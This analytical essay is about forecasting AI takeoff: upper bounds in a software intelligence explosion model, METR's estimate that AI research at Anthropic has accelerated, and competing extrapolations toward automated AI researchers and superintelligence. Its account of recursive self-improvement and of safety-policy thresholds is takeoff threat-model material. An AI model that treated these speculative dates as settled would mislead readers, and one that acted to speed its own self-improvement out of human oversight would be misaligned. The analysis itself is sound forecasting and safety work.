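An upper bound has to hold in every run, so none of these percentages is a bound. A probability interval, such as the range containing the middle 80% of runs, leaves out a fifth of the runs and depends on how likely the modeller thinks each input value is. A modeller can calculate an upper bound from the ends of the input ranges only if the output always moves in the same direction as each input rises, those ends are the true extremes, and the real process belongs to the family of models being used.

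Three of the four inputs meet the first condition, since a higher initial speed-up, a higher r or more distant limits can only increase the progress made in a year. The discount p does not. A higher p strengthens whatever feedback is already under way, so it speeds up a run in which r is above 1 and slows down one in which r is below 1. With the other inputs at their slowest (a speed-up of 2, an r of 0.4 and limits six orders of magnitude away), the first year brings 0.7 years of progress if p is 0.15 and 0.4 years if p is 0.6. If r starts above 1 and later falls below it, both effects occur in the same run, and the fastest value of p may lie in the middle of its range. A modeller should therefore test several values of p, not just the two ends.

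At the fast extreme, the speed-up is 32, r is 3.6 and software's limits are 16 orders of magnitude, or 128 doublings, away. If p is 0.6, the first 125 doublings take less than 12 days. If p is 0.15, they take about seven weeks, but progress slows less near the end and software reaches its limits in a little over four months. The ranges therefore allow from 0.4 to 16 years of progress in one year.

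This fortyfold range is a poor guide to what is likely. The model draws its inputs independently, so there is a one in a thousand chance that the speed-up, r and the limits all fall in the fastest tenth of their ranges. Some combinations of inputs also produce impossibly fast research. In the fast run with p at 0.6, software at one point doubles in less than a thousandth of a second, because the model has no minimum generation time.

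A modeller can sometimes get a tighter bound by replacing several uncertain inputs with one firmer belief. Ten years of progress in one year requires a software doubling every 4.6 days on average. If no doubling could take less than a week, a year would contain at most 52 doublings, or 6.5 years of progress, whatever the values of r and the limits. If the modeller is instead sure that r will never exceed 1, doublings never get shorter, and the years of progress in the first year can't exceed half the initial speed-up, which is 4 years at the median speed-up of 8.

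Without such a belief, the upper bound of 16 years comes entirely from the top of the range for the effective limits, the input with the weakest evidence. The initial speed-up and r only determine how soon software reaches those limits.

The third condition, that some version of the model describes reality, is the hardest to check. Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity of substitution between labour and computation to 1. If the true value is lower, a shortage of experiments could make progress slower than the slow extreme. They also assume that people never pause the research to understand it or make it safe.

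Progress could also exceed the upper bound if other assumptions fail. Hardware would probably keep growing during takeoff, and Davidson roughly estimated that this would add one year of progress per year, half directly and half by speeding up software research. Another reader replied that ten times the computation should make progress about eight times as fast. Davidson agreed that progress would be faster, but expected it to slow again soon after r fell below 1, so a year that would otherwise have brought ten years of progress might bring only 11.

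The model's assumption that r falls steadily is also a guess. If r starts at 4 and the limits are 15 orders of magnitude away, r stays above 1 for the first 11 orders of magnitude. Davidson thinks this is probably too generous, since a high r at the start is weak evidence about returns much later. He also calls data one of the model's biggest weaknesses. Earlier AI systems learned from the existing internet, but during takeoff AI would have to produce much of its own training material, and the model has no separate term for that.

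### Working backwards from an outcome

A reverse calculation starts with an outcome and finds the inputs that would produce it. Davidson and Houlden do this for an outcome of 30 years of progress in one year. Since their model counts each order of magnitude of software improvement as a year of progress, software would need to improve by about 30 orders of magnitude after full automation, almost twice the top of their range.

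For comparison, Forethought estimates that physical limits would allow better chip technology to add about six orders of magnitude to the 12 from software. Making more chips could add another five using solar energy captured on Earth, for a total of 23, or another 14 using all the energy the Sun emits, for a total of 32. Software alone would therefore have to contribute nearly as much as the larger of these totals.

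Davidson and Houlden think 30 years of AI progress in one year would more plausibly come from a new paradigm that improves AI enormously without a large increase in effective compute. They conclude that progress averaged over a year "won't be 30X faster absent a major paradigm shift". That exception covers everything outside the family of models they use, so their model can't be used to estimate how likely such a shift is.

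The same method works for less extreme outcomes. The table gives the requirements for each amount of progress in one year, with p fixed at 0.3.

| Progress in one year | Other inputs | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | r of 1.2, limits 11 orders of magnitude away | Initial speed-up of about 5 or more |
| 10 years | Speed-up of 8, limits 16 orders of magnitude away | r of about 1.5 or more |
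| 10 years | Speed-up of 8, limits 11 orders of magnitude away | r of about 2.2 or more |
| 10 years | Limits less than 10 orders of magnitude away | Impossible at any speed-up or r |
| 30 years | Any | Limits at least 30 orders of magnitude away |

These requirements are easier to argue about than a single probability. Someone who expects ten years of progress in one year, and accepts the median speed-up and limits, has to defend an r of at least 2.2. Among the software fields for which Erdil and colleagues estimated r, only solvers for logical satisfiability problems had a central estimate that high. Three years of progress needs a speed-up of only 5, which is below the median and nearly all the estimates behind it.

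### The dispute over the limits

In the online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the model was far more detailed than its inputs justified. Davidson and Houlden guessed, for example, that better learning algorithms could let AI learn 3 to 30 times as efficiently as humans. The reader asked why the figure couldn't be 300 or 3 million, since known physical limits barely constrain it. The reader also pointed out that several estimates of the initial speed-up came from asking a few researchers to guess. People who saw growth equations and a Monte Carlo simulation in a 40-page paper would probably overestimate the evidence behind the forecast.

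Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it approaches each input from several angles. Writing out the equations lets other people change the assumptions and see how the results change, as the reader who explained the 60% and 20% figures had done. To estimate the limits, he had interviewed people about possible improvements, asked them to guess the size of each, and got others to review the results.

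He accepted much of the criticism of those guesses and agreed that the true uncertainty about the limits was much wider than the simulated range. He removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of its aim and added warnings about guesswork. But he rejected the claim that the paper contained no evidence about the size of an explosion. The evidence on r leaves a real chance that r is already below 1, which would make any explosion short. And many technologies have never improved by ten orders of magnitude, so even if r starts above 1, it could easily fall below 1 along the way.

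Those arguments help in judging what is likely, but they don't put an upper bound on the limits. The table stops at a 300-fold gain from better teaching material, and nothing in the paper rules out a 3,000-fold gain. The top of the range is therefore a high guess.

A second reader noticed that an earlier version of the paper had added the high guesses up to 12 orders of magnitude, when the correct total was 14. This reader didn't find 14 absurdly high, since the cost of a transistor fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson corrected the sum but kept the reduced figure of 10 in the main simulation.

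He then reran the model with 16 in place of 10, which moved the most distant limits from 16 to 22 orders of magnitude away. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of ten years rose from roughly 15% to roughly 25%, and the chance of more than 15 years in four months rose from about zero to about 10%. The weak evidence on limits therefore barely affects the 60% figure, but it makes the 20% figure unreliable and means the upper bound has almost no support.

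## Fitting a model to measured acceleration

In 2025 Davidson and Houlden had to guess how much AI would speed up research. By November 2026 METR had estimated how much faster one company was already progressing, and forecasters put that estimate into their models within days. Their dates for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers range from February 2027 to mid-2028, but most of the evidence comes from that same company.

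### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work with the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed around fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

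Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and METR had the right to disclose any removal. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. A modeller would need this material to work out why progress sped up.

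METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though Bot Mutiny notes that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely performance on them tracks broader abilities. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

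Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the statistical interval. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

The result also depends on models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recently added internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, he says, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The same few points can fit either a single jump or a lasting change of pace, but only a lasting change justifies extrapolating a steeper trend.

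METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but it calls this figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and thinks other factors contributed in late 2025.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that depends on this attribution. It applies once the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI could plausibly explain the increase. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold in July.

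### No speed-up at Google DeepMind

A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computation and organisational investment.

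Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind later called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Both statements could be true, since the gains may have come after the October report, or AI may have helped keep progress on its trend as ideas became harder to find. In the second case, AI would be doing a growing share of the work without the index accelerating.

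Fitting the same equations to DeepMind's index instead of Anthropic's would give a starting acceleration of about 1 and a much later date. The share of code that AI writes cannot show which company is the better guide, because it was high at DeepMind even though the pace stayed the same.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards in four steps from METR's estimate to the labour uplift that could produce it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

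| Quantity | Cotra's estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pace of progress | 2 times the old pace | Benchmark scores track effective compute |
| Pace of software progress | 2–3 times | Training computation kept growing at its old rate |
| Labour uplift when progress first doubled | 4–9 times | Labour and computation for experiments matter equally |
| Labour uplift by late 2026 | About 10 times | Faster progress has used up easy ideas |

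The step from overall progress to software follows from the definition of effective compute. Its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of training computation and software efficiency. If training computation keeps its old rate, software has to supply the whole increase. Suppose software used to supply a share s of the total. For the total to double,

software speed-up = 1 + 1/s

If s is a half, software must progress three times as fast as before, and if s is two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain. Other published growth rates give different results. If training computation grows fivefold a year and software threefold, s is 0.41 and the required speed-up is 3.5. If software instead grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, the required speed-up is 2.7.

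This step also relies on the index tracking effective compute. If Anthropic had become better at raising benchmark scores in particular, the index would rise faster without a matching change in effective compute.

Cotra then uses the Cobb–Douglas form with equal weights for labour and computation, and assumes that the computation available for experiments stayed on its old trend. The software speed-up is the square root of the labour uplift, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 implies a labour uplift of 4 to 9. With the one-third weight that Ho and Whitfill gave to labour, the uplift would be 8 to 27. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, extra labour could at most double the pace of software progress, so no labour uplift could produce a speed-up of 3.

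The last step accounts for the fact that ideas get harder to find, which growth in staff and computation used to offset. Faster software progress uses up the easier improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra raises her estimate to "maybe" 10 for this reason, and says that a substantially higher or lower number is plausible.

Her adjustment is smaller when r, the returns to software research, is higher. Suppose software efficiency used to triple each year and then grew 2.5 times as fast for six months, ending 2.3 times as high as on the old trend. Without the adjustment, the labour uplift would be 2.5², or about 6. If r is 3, the adjustment raises the research needed by a further factor of 1.3 and the uplift to 11. If r is 1, the factor is 2.3 and the uplift is 32. A final figure near 10 therefore suggests either high returns or an acceleration that has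 not lasted long.

Cotra notes that her result fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift from internal models at about 12. Such reports are weak support because experienced developers in an early METR trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about as much.

An uplift of 10 also does more than a tenfold increase in staff would, because teams duplicate work and wait for one another. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She adds that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. That claim depends on a rule for how fast the uplift will grow, which none of the four links provides.

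### Five ways to extend the trend

Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Model, tried several such rules in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They estimate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. That is close to 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, which is 2^0.8, or 1.74.

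The main milestone is the "Superhuman AI Researcher", which a company reaches roughly when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI.

| Model | Rule | Date of the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's judgement about research keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
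| Automation levels | Research tasks keep moving to higher levels of automation at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each further point on the capabilities index multiplies uplift by a factor that rises linearly | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Better software speeds up software research, and the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself | Some time in 2027 |

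Research taste is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. The model that extrapolates it includes no further acceleration, so it gives a date in 2027 only because recent progress has been faster than the historical trend. That date is July or September, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the parameters.

The models of labour uplift and automation levels also leave out any speed-up from future automation, which would tend to make their dates too late. But staff may overstate their uplift, which would make the mid-2028 date too early. The automation model uses a chart Anthropic published of the share of its research done by AI. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

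The two dates for uplift per index point use the same end point for the data but assume different amounts of uplift a year ago. If AI was already providing some uplift then, as the staff reported, the rule gives December 2027. It gives July if AI did no meaningful automation at that time, because the entire speed-up then happened within twelve months.

Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if a software intelligence explosion happens. Lifland and colleagues infer that the milestone for AI researchers would come some time before that. Conditioning on an explosion already assumes that r and the other parameters are high enough for progress to accelerate on its own.

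Four of the five models can give a date in the second half of 2027, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the models share much of their data and several simply extend a recent trend. If Anthropic's pace turned out to be a temporary spurt, those several models would all be wrong.

### Keeping only the runs that match

Lifland and colleagues also used METR's estimate to filter the runs of their larger model, the AI Futures Model. They left its parameter ranges unchanged and kept only the runs in which AI had sped up overall progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In half of the remaining runs, the automated researcher arrives by February 2027.

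This date is earlier than the one from extending research taste in a straight line. The remaining paths include the effect of further automation and usually start from a higher level of skill. On the median path, AI's research taste had already reached that of a median human researcher by September 2026.

Filtering keeps the parameters consistent with one another. For example, a path with a high labour uplift must also have a strong enough bottleneck elsewhere to hold the overall speed-up at 1.7. But the method can only choose among paths the model already contains, so it returns a date even if the model is wrong about how research works.

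Here the fit relied on very unusual paths. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The February date therefore depends on the extreme ends of the original ranges. Modellers rarely have much evidence about the shape of such extremes, and nobody had chosen these ones for this use.

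When the modellers also required AI to have sped up progress by 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. This extra condition removed most of the paths that reached 1.7 in November, because they had risen faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in those six months.

### One measurement and nine dates

A small calculation shows why the earlier figure matters so much. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extrapolated the uplift from AI coding tools by subtracting 1, since an uplift of 1 means AI has no effect, and assuming that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. The same rule works for the overall pace of progress.

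Suppose AI had raised the pace to 1.7 times its old level by the start of November 2026. If the multiple was 1.2 in May, the amount above 1 grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, so it doubled every 3.3 months. The modeller then needs a threshold for full automation. The table uses 2, 5 and 20, the lowest, average and highest overall speed-ups from Davidson and Houlden's survey of researchers.

| Pace in May 2026 | Doubling time of the extra | Date if the threshold is 2 | Date if it is 5 | Date if it is 20 |
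|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.1 months | December 2026 | April 2027 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 3.3 months | December 2026 | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| 1.35 | 6 months | February 2027 | February 2028 | March 2029 |

All nine dates are consistent with the November measurement, but they span more than two years because that measurement does not determine the slope or the threshold. The lowest threshold already looks implausible because it would put full automation within weeks or months of METR's assessment that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

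Uncertainty in the measurement makes the spread much wider. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 or 3. If AI caused 80% of it on a logarithmic scale, AI's contribution would be a pace of 1.2 or 2.4. With a pace of exactly 1.2 in May and a threshold of 5, the date would be December 2035 in the slow case and February 2027 in the fast one. The slow case is so late because the pace would hardly have changed since May.

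### Growth in research computation

METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration, but growth in the computation used for experiments could still be a cause. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this growth reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

He uses a Cobb–Douglas rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

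software progress = labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

If AI triples what researchers can do, they have three times as many ideas to test, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to triple the computation for experiments. Software progress then triples. Without the extra computation, progress would speed up by a factor of only 3^0.55, or about 1.8. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and computation for 45%. Applying this split to the 80% that METR attributed to AI leaves 44% for AI itself.

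The argument assumes that Anthropic can obtain more research computation without paying much more for each additional unit. That may not hold, since the company has to buy scarce chips or divert them from training and serving customers. If the cost of an additional unit rose 2.4-fold with every doubling of research computation, Anthropic would add far less computation, and labour would account for 80% of the combined gain under the same equation.

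Tadepalli's argument requires research computation to have started growing faster than before, and data on total spending don't show whether it did. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but that total includes computation for customers. Steady fourfold annual growth would also be part of the old trend, so it couldn't explain an acceleration.

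Part of the disagreement may be about how much of the gain to credit to AI. If Anthropic bought more computation because AI gave it more ideas to test, then in one sense AI caused the whole gain. But a model of a software intelligence explosion holds hardware fixed, so it should include only the part of the gain that would remain without the extra computation.

An AI share of 44% corresponds to a pace of about 1.36 instead of 1.74. In the small model above, with a pace of 1.2 in May and a threshold of 5, this moves the date from July 2027 to December 2028. But if research computation was already growing faster before May, the same correction lowers the May pace to about 1.1, and the date becomes October 2027. The effect on the forecast depends mostly on when the extra computation arrived, and much less on how much of the total gain it explains.

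Lifland and colleagues estimate a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In response, Tadepalli (2026) also argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR studied only the automation of AI research. An automated researcher might still lack data from other fields. Many people who expect a slow takeoff already believed this would be the obstacle, so METR's estimate gives them no reason to change their minds.

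### The three stages of the feedback loop

Faster progress today could bring automation sooner without making that progress self-sustaining. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the report is strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner than he had expected, because AI already helps more and is improving faster. After examining each stage of the feedback loop, he finds the report only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion.

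The first stage of the loop is the effect of AI capability on research labour. Over the period METR studied, the capabilities index rose by about two years' worth of normal progress. That rise apparently added much more labour than Davidson would have expected, so he now thinks this effect is much stronger than he previously thought.

More labour then has to produce more research. Progress sped up even though training computation didn't grow faster. This is evidence against the most extreme bottleneck, in which extra labour barely helps unless growth in computation also accelerates. Davidson finds a milder bottleneck more plausible, in which computation limits progress to several times today's pace. A doubling of the pace is too small to test that. For example, the CES formula gives a 16-fold ceiling for an elasticity of 0.8, and a company at two or three times its old pace would see few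 signs of it.

The measurement also can't show what would happen if hardware stopped growing, since Anthropic's training runs kept growing. Some of the company's new algorithms may help only at the larger scale. METR saw no significant bottlenecks for the next twelve months, which Davidson counts as slight evidence against such problems. But METR was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several of the bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that this stage is only slightly stronger than he had thought.

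The feedback loop is complete when more research raises capability. METR thinks factors other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If some of these factors led the same amount of research to produce more progress, returns to research are a little higher than Davidson had believed.

His estimates for the separate stages depend on one another. If AI supplied little extra labour, something else must explain the faster progress, such as higher returns to research or faster growth in inputs like hiring or research computation. Tadepalli argues that computation did grow faster. Davidson thinks the result "could still go either way" and is less confident of an explosion than Lifland and colleagues.

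### Why one speed-up cannot identify several parameters

A measured speed-up gives the modeller one equation. In the Cobb–Douglas form it is

software speed-up = L^w × K^(1 − w)

Here L is the labour uplift, K is research computation relative to its old trend, and w is labour's weight. If software supplied half of earlier progress, the doubled overall pace makes the left side equal 3. The right side has three unknowns, and many combinations of them satisfy the equation.

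| Labour's weight, w | Labour uplift, L | Research computation, K | r needed for an explosion on fixed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 1 | More than 2 |
| 1/3 | 27 | 1 | More than 3 |
| 0.55 | 3 | 3 | More than 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 9 | More than 2 |

In the last row, AI contributes nothing, and the company has run many more experiments than it would have on its old trend. METR's interviews and its guess that AI causes most of the acceleration count against that row. They give little reason to prefer any one of the other three rows, across which the labour uplift varies ninefold.

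The three rows also imply different futures. If Anthropic's computation stopped growing, a company in the second row would need much higher returns to keep accelerating than one in the third. The equation can't determine r from a measurement at one date, because r governs how the speed-up changes as software improves. It also doesn't give the threshold for full automation.

More precise data would not solve this. If METR had found that progress was exactly 2.00 times as fast, every row of the table would still fit. To get a single date, a forecaster has to fix the remaining parameters using other evidence or judgement, and the date depends on those choices. In Bodkin's variant of these forecasts, changing one parameter moves the date from June 2027 to February 2029.

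Measurements of other quantities would help more. A series of speed-ups measured over time would show whether the pace is still rising, as the May figure does in the filtered model. Separate data on research computation would determine K. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate their computation and how much of their research AI performs, and it includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Regular publication could show whether research computation has started to grow faster, which a single snapshot can't.

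Even if K is known, a high uplift with a low weight on labour would look the same as a low uplift with a high weight. To tell them apart, one input has to change while the other stays fixed, as in the randomised experiments that Cunningham and colleagues suggest.

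## When the choice of curve decides the date

Even after setting every parameter, a forecaster still has to choose the shape of the curve that extrapolates today's measurements. The timelines model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 shows how much the forecast date depends on that choice. Readers reran its code with different inputs, and the forecasters replied in detail.

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic used the model to estimate when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extends the trend in METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the best AI systems complete 80% of the time. In early 2025 this was about 15 minutes. Each forecaster guessed what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's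 central guess was 1.5 months and Lifland's was ten years.

### A curve that reaches infinity on schedule

The forecasters gave roughly 45% of the weight to a curve in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. They gave most of the rest to ordinary exponential growth and 10% to a slower curve.

On the accelerating curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the tenth 1.7. The first n doublings together take

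4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ (1 − 0.9) months

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months, ten times the length of the first doubling. Counting from April 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in January 2029.

The table compares this curve with a constant doubling time, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year.

| Starting horizon | Threshold | Doublings needed | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 | Months if each takes 10% less than the last |
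|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52.1 | 234 | 44.8 |
| Any | Infinite | Infinitely many | Never | 45 |

The gap between the two forecasters' thresholds shifts the forecast date by more than two years if the doubling time is constant, but by less than eight months on the accelerating curve. On that curve, even an AI that could do only 15 nanoseconds of work would become a superhuman coder before 2029.

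The date when the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and the percentage by which each successive doubling time shrinks. The horizon becomes infinite after 90 months, in late 2032, with a 5% reduction and after 22.5 months, in early 2027, with a 20% reduction. The published model drew the first doubling time from a range of about 2.5 to 9 months but fixed the reduction at 10% in every run.

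Mathematically, this is the feedback law with r at about 1.18, but the doublings get shorter for a different reason. In the feedback law they get shorter because better AI does more research, whereas here the forecasters thought that going from one-month to two-month tasks would be easier for AI than going from one-day to two-day tasks. The forecasters then added AI's help with research as a separate multiplier on all the curves, so even their "exponential" case grew faster than exponentially over time.

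### The starting value and the fit to the past

Peter Johnson, a reader who reran the code, objected that the result barely depended on how long a task AI could currently do. When he cut the starting horizon by a factor of 60 billion, from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder stayed at around 2026 to 2028, and the median moved from about 2027 to 2035. Almost half of the runs used the accelerating curve, in which the horizon would reach infinity within 25 to 90 months whatever its starting value, so these runs largely determined the early and middle parts of the forecast.

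Lifland first replied that medians eight years apart were very different results. He later agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the horizon started very low. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) proposes fixing this by tying the doubling time to the horizon instead of the calendar. If AI starts one doubling lower, at 7.5 minutes, its first doubling should take 4.5 ÷ 0.9, or 5 months, and its horizon should become infinite five months later than before. By the same rule, an AI that started at 15 nanoseconds would need about 163 years to reach an infinite horizon.

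This makes the starting value matter again, but only if a modeller changes both inputs together. In the original code the two inputs were independent, and halving the starting horizon would delay Lifland's ten-year threshold by less than a month.

A second critic, a computational physicist who writes as titotal, extended the model backwards and found that its central accelerating curve fit METR's earlier measurements poorly. The model also implied that AI progress in early 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were speeding up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

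The cause was a programming error. The model interpolated between AI's present effect on the pace of research, a multiple of 1.1, and the multiple of 8.5 that Lifland expected when a superhuman coder arrived. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of those two numbers, 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the parts above 1 and then add the 1 back, which gives √(0.1 × 7.5) + 1, or 1.87. The code therefore assumed much more help from AI in the middle years than he intended, and correcting it made the median date nine months later.

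With the error fixed, the accelerating curve fits the past much better. The forecasters attribute this largely to luck, because they had not checked the fit before publication. The exponential curve now fits the earliest points worse, because the model used a doubling time of 4.5 months and the historical one was about seven. Together, the corrections and improvements moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

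### Reasons for the accelerating curve

Titotal's larger complaint was that the forecasters had given little reason to choose this curve over others that also accelerate. To show how much such curves can differ, titotal fitted two of them, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's eleven data points. Both matched the points closely, but by 2030 one had become infinite and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

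The forecasters originally argued for the curve partly on the grounds that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. Titotal replied that a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is, which weakens the case for the curve, and the forecasters withdrew the argument. They had also cited the shorter doubling times measured since 2024. Johnson objected that AI's help with research could explain that speed-up by itself, and the model already included that help separately, so the forecasters were counting the same evidence twice. They now agree that the recent speed-up is weak evidence for the curve.

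They still concluded that 45% had been too little weight. Their main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Titotal doubts that an infinite horizon makes sense, because a person with unlimited time could accomplish an enormous amount. The forecasters answer that the horizon measures AI against people, so an AI only has to complete whatever people can complete, at a high enough rate.

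Even if that answer is right, it doesn't determine when the acceleration starts. The horizon could double every 4.5 months until it reached ten years, and only then start growing faster. It would still become infinite, but it would reach Lifland's threshold three years later than on the published curve. The forecasters accept that such a late change is conceivable but consider a gradual one more likely.

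They argue for a gradual change because long projects all draw on similar skills, such as planning, breaking up a problem and noticing mistakes. An AI that improves at these skills should therefore improve at many long tasks at once, whereas short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge. Lifland tested the idea against his own intuitions by estimating how hard successive doublings would be, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks gave a reduction of about 7% per doubling. Comparing weeks with years gave about 30%. If the reduction is constant, the curve reaches infinity in 14 times the duration of the first doubling at 7%, and in 3.3 times that duration at 30%.

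His intuitions therefore don't fit any curve with a constant reduction. The forecasters tried other functions but found none that was better and about as simple, so they kept the old form, with a central estimate of 8% for the reduction. They also lengthened the first doubling to between 5.5 and 6 months. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the two changes move the point where the curve reaches infinity from 45 months away to about 70.

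Later measurements have not settled the shape either. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best horizon at 50% success would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, when the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, managed about five. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March METR had put its successor, which came two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. But the test had very few tasks left that were hard enough for these models, and the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end would mean almost no progress and the upper end nearly four doublings, so this measurement is compatible with either curve.

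The comparison is less favourable on real research work. Naam calculates that the horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario are 111 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal tasks at 80% success, and 114 times as long as Google's, a gap of almost seven doublings in both cases.

### More steps and more guesses

The forecasters preferred their second method, which splits the path to a superhuman coder into stages. It starts from the date when AI matches the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR. It then extends the time horizon to a lower threshold and adds several further gaps to cross, such as learning to work on larger bodies of code and becoming cheap and fast enough.

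The first stage nominally came from an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores. Such a fit can't locate the ceiling until progress has begun to slow, so the forecasters assumed a ceiling of 2.0, above the best human score of 1.5. They reported that other ceilings made little difference, but they had tried only values between 1.75 and 2.25. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the best human score. The simulation actually used dates that each forecaster had adjusted by judgement. The original write-up didn't make this clear, but the forecasters have since clarified it.

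By titotal's count, the central values were about 18 months for the time-horizon stage and 24.5 months for the gaps, so more than half of that time was a direct guess about the future. The stages reduced the curve's influence, but they made the result depend on numbers that nobody could check against past data. With Lifland's settings, this method gave a median of December 2028, 16 months later than the simple method.

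*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) uses the same approach on a larger scale for the period after the superhuman coder. It estimates how long people alone would need to reach each new milestone on fixed hardware, then divides that time by the speed-up that AI would provide. The table uses the paper's median figures, assuming that the speed-up grows by a constant percentage for each year's worth of human progress.

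| Stage | Years with human researchers only | Speed-up at the start and end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to AI that matches the best researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| To AI vastly better than the best researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
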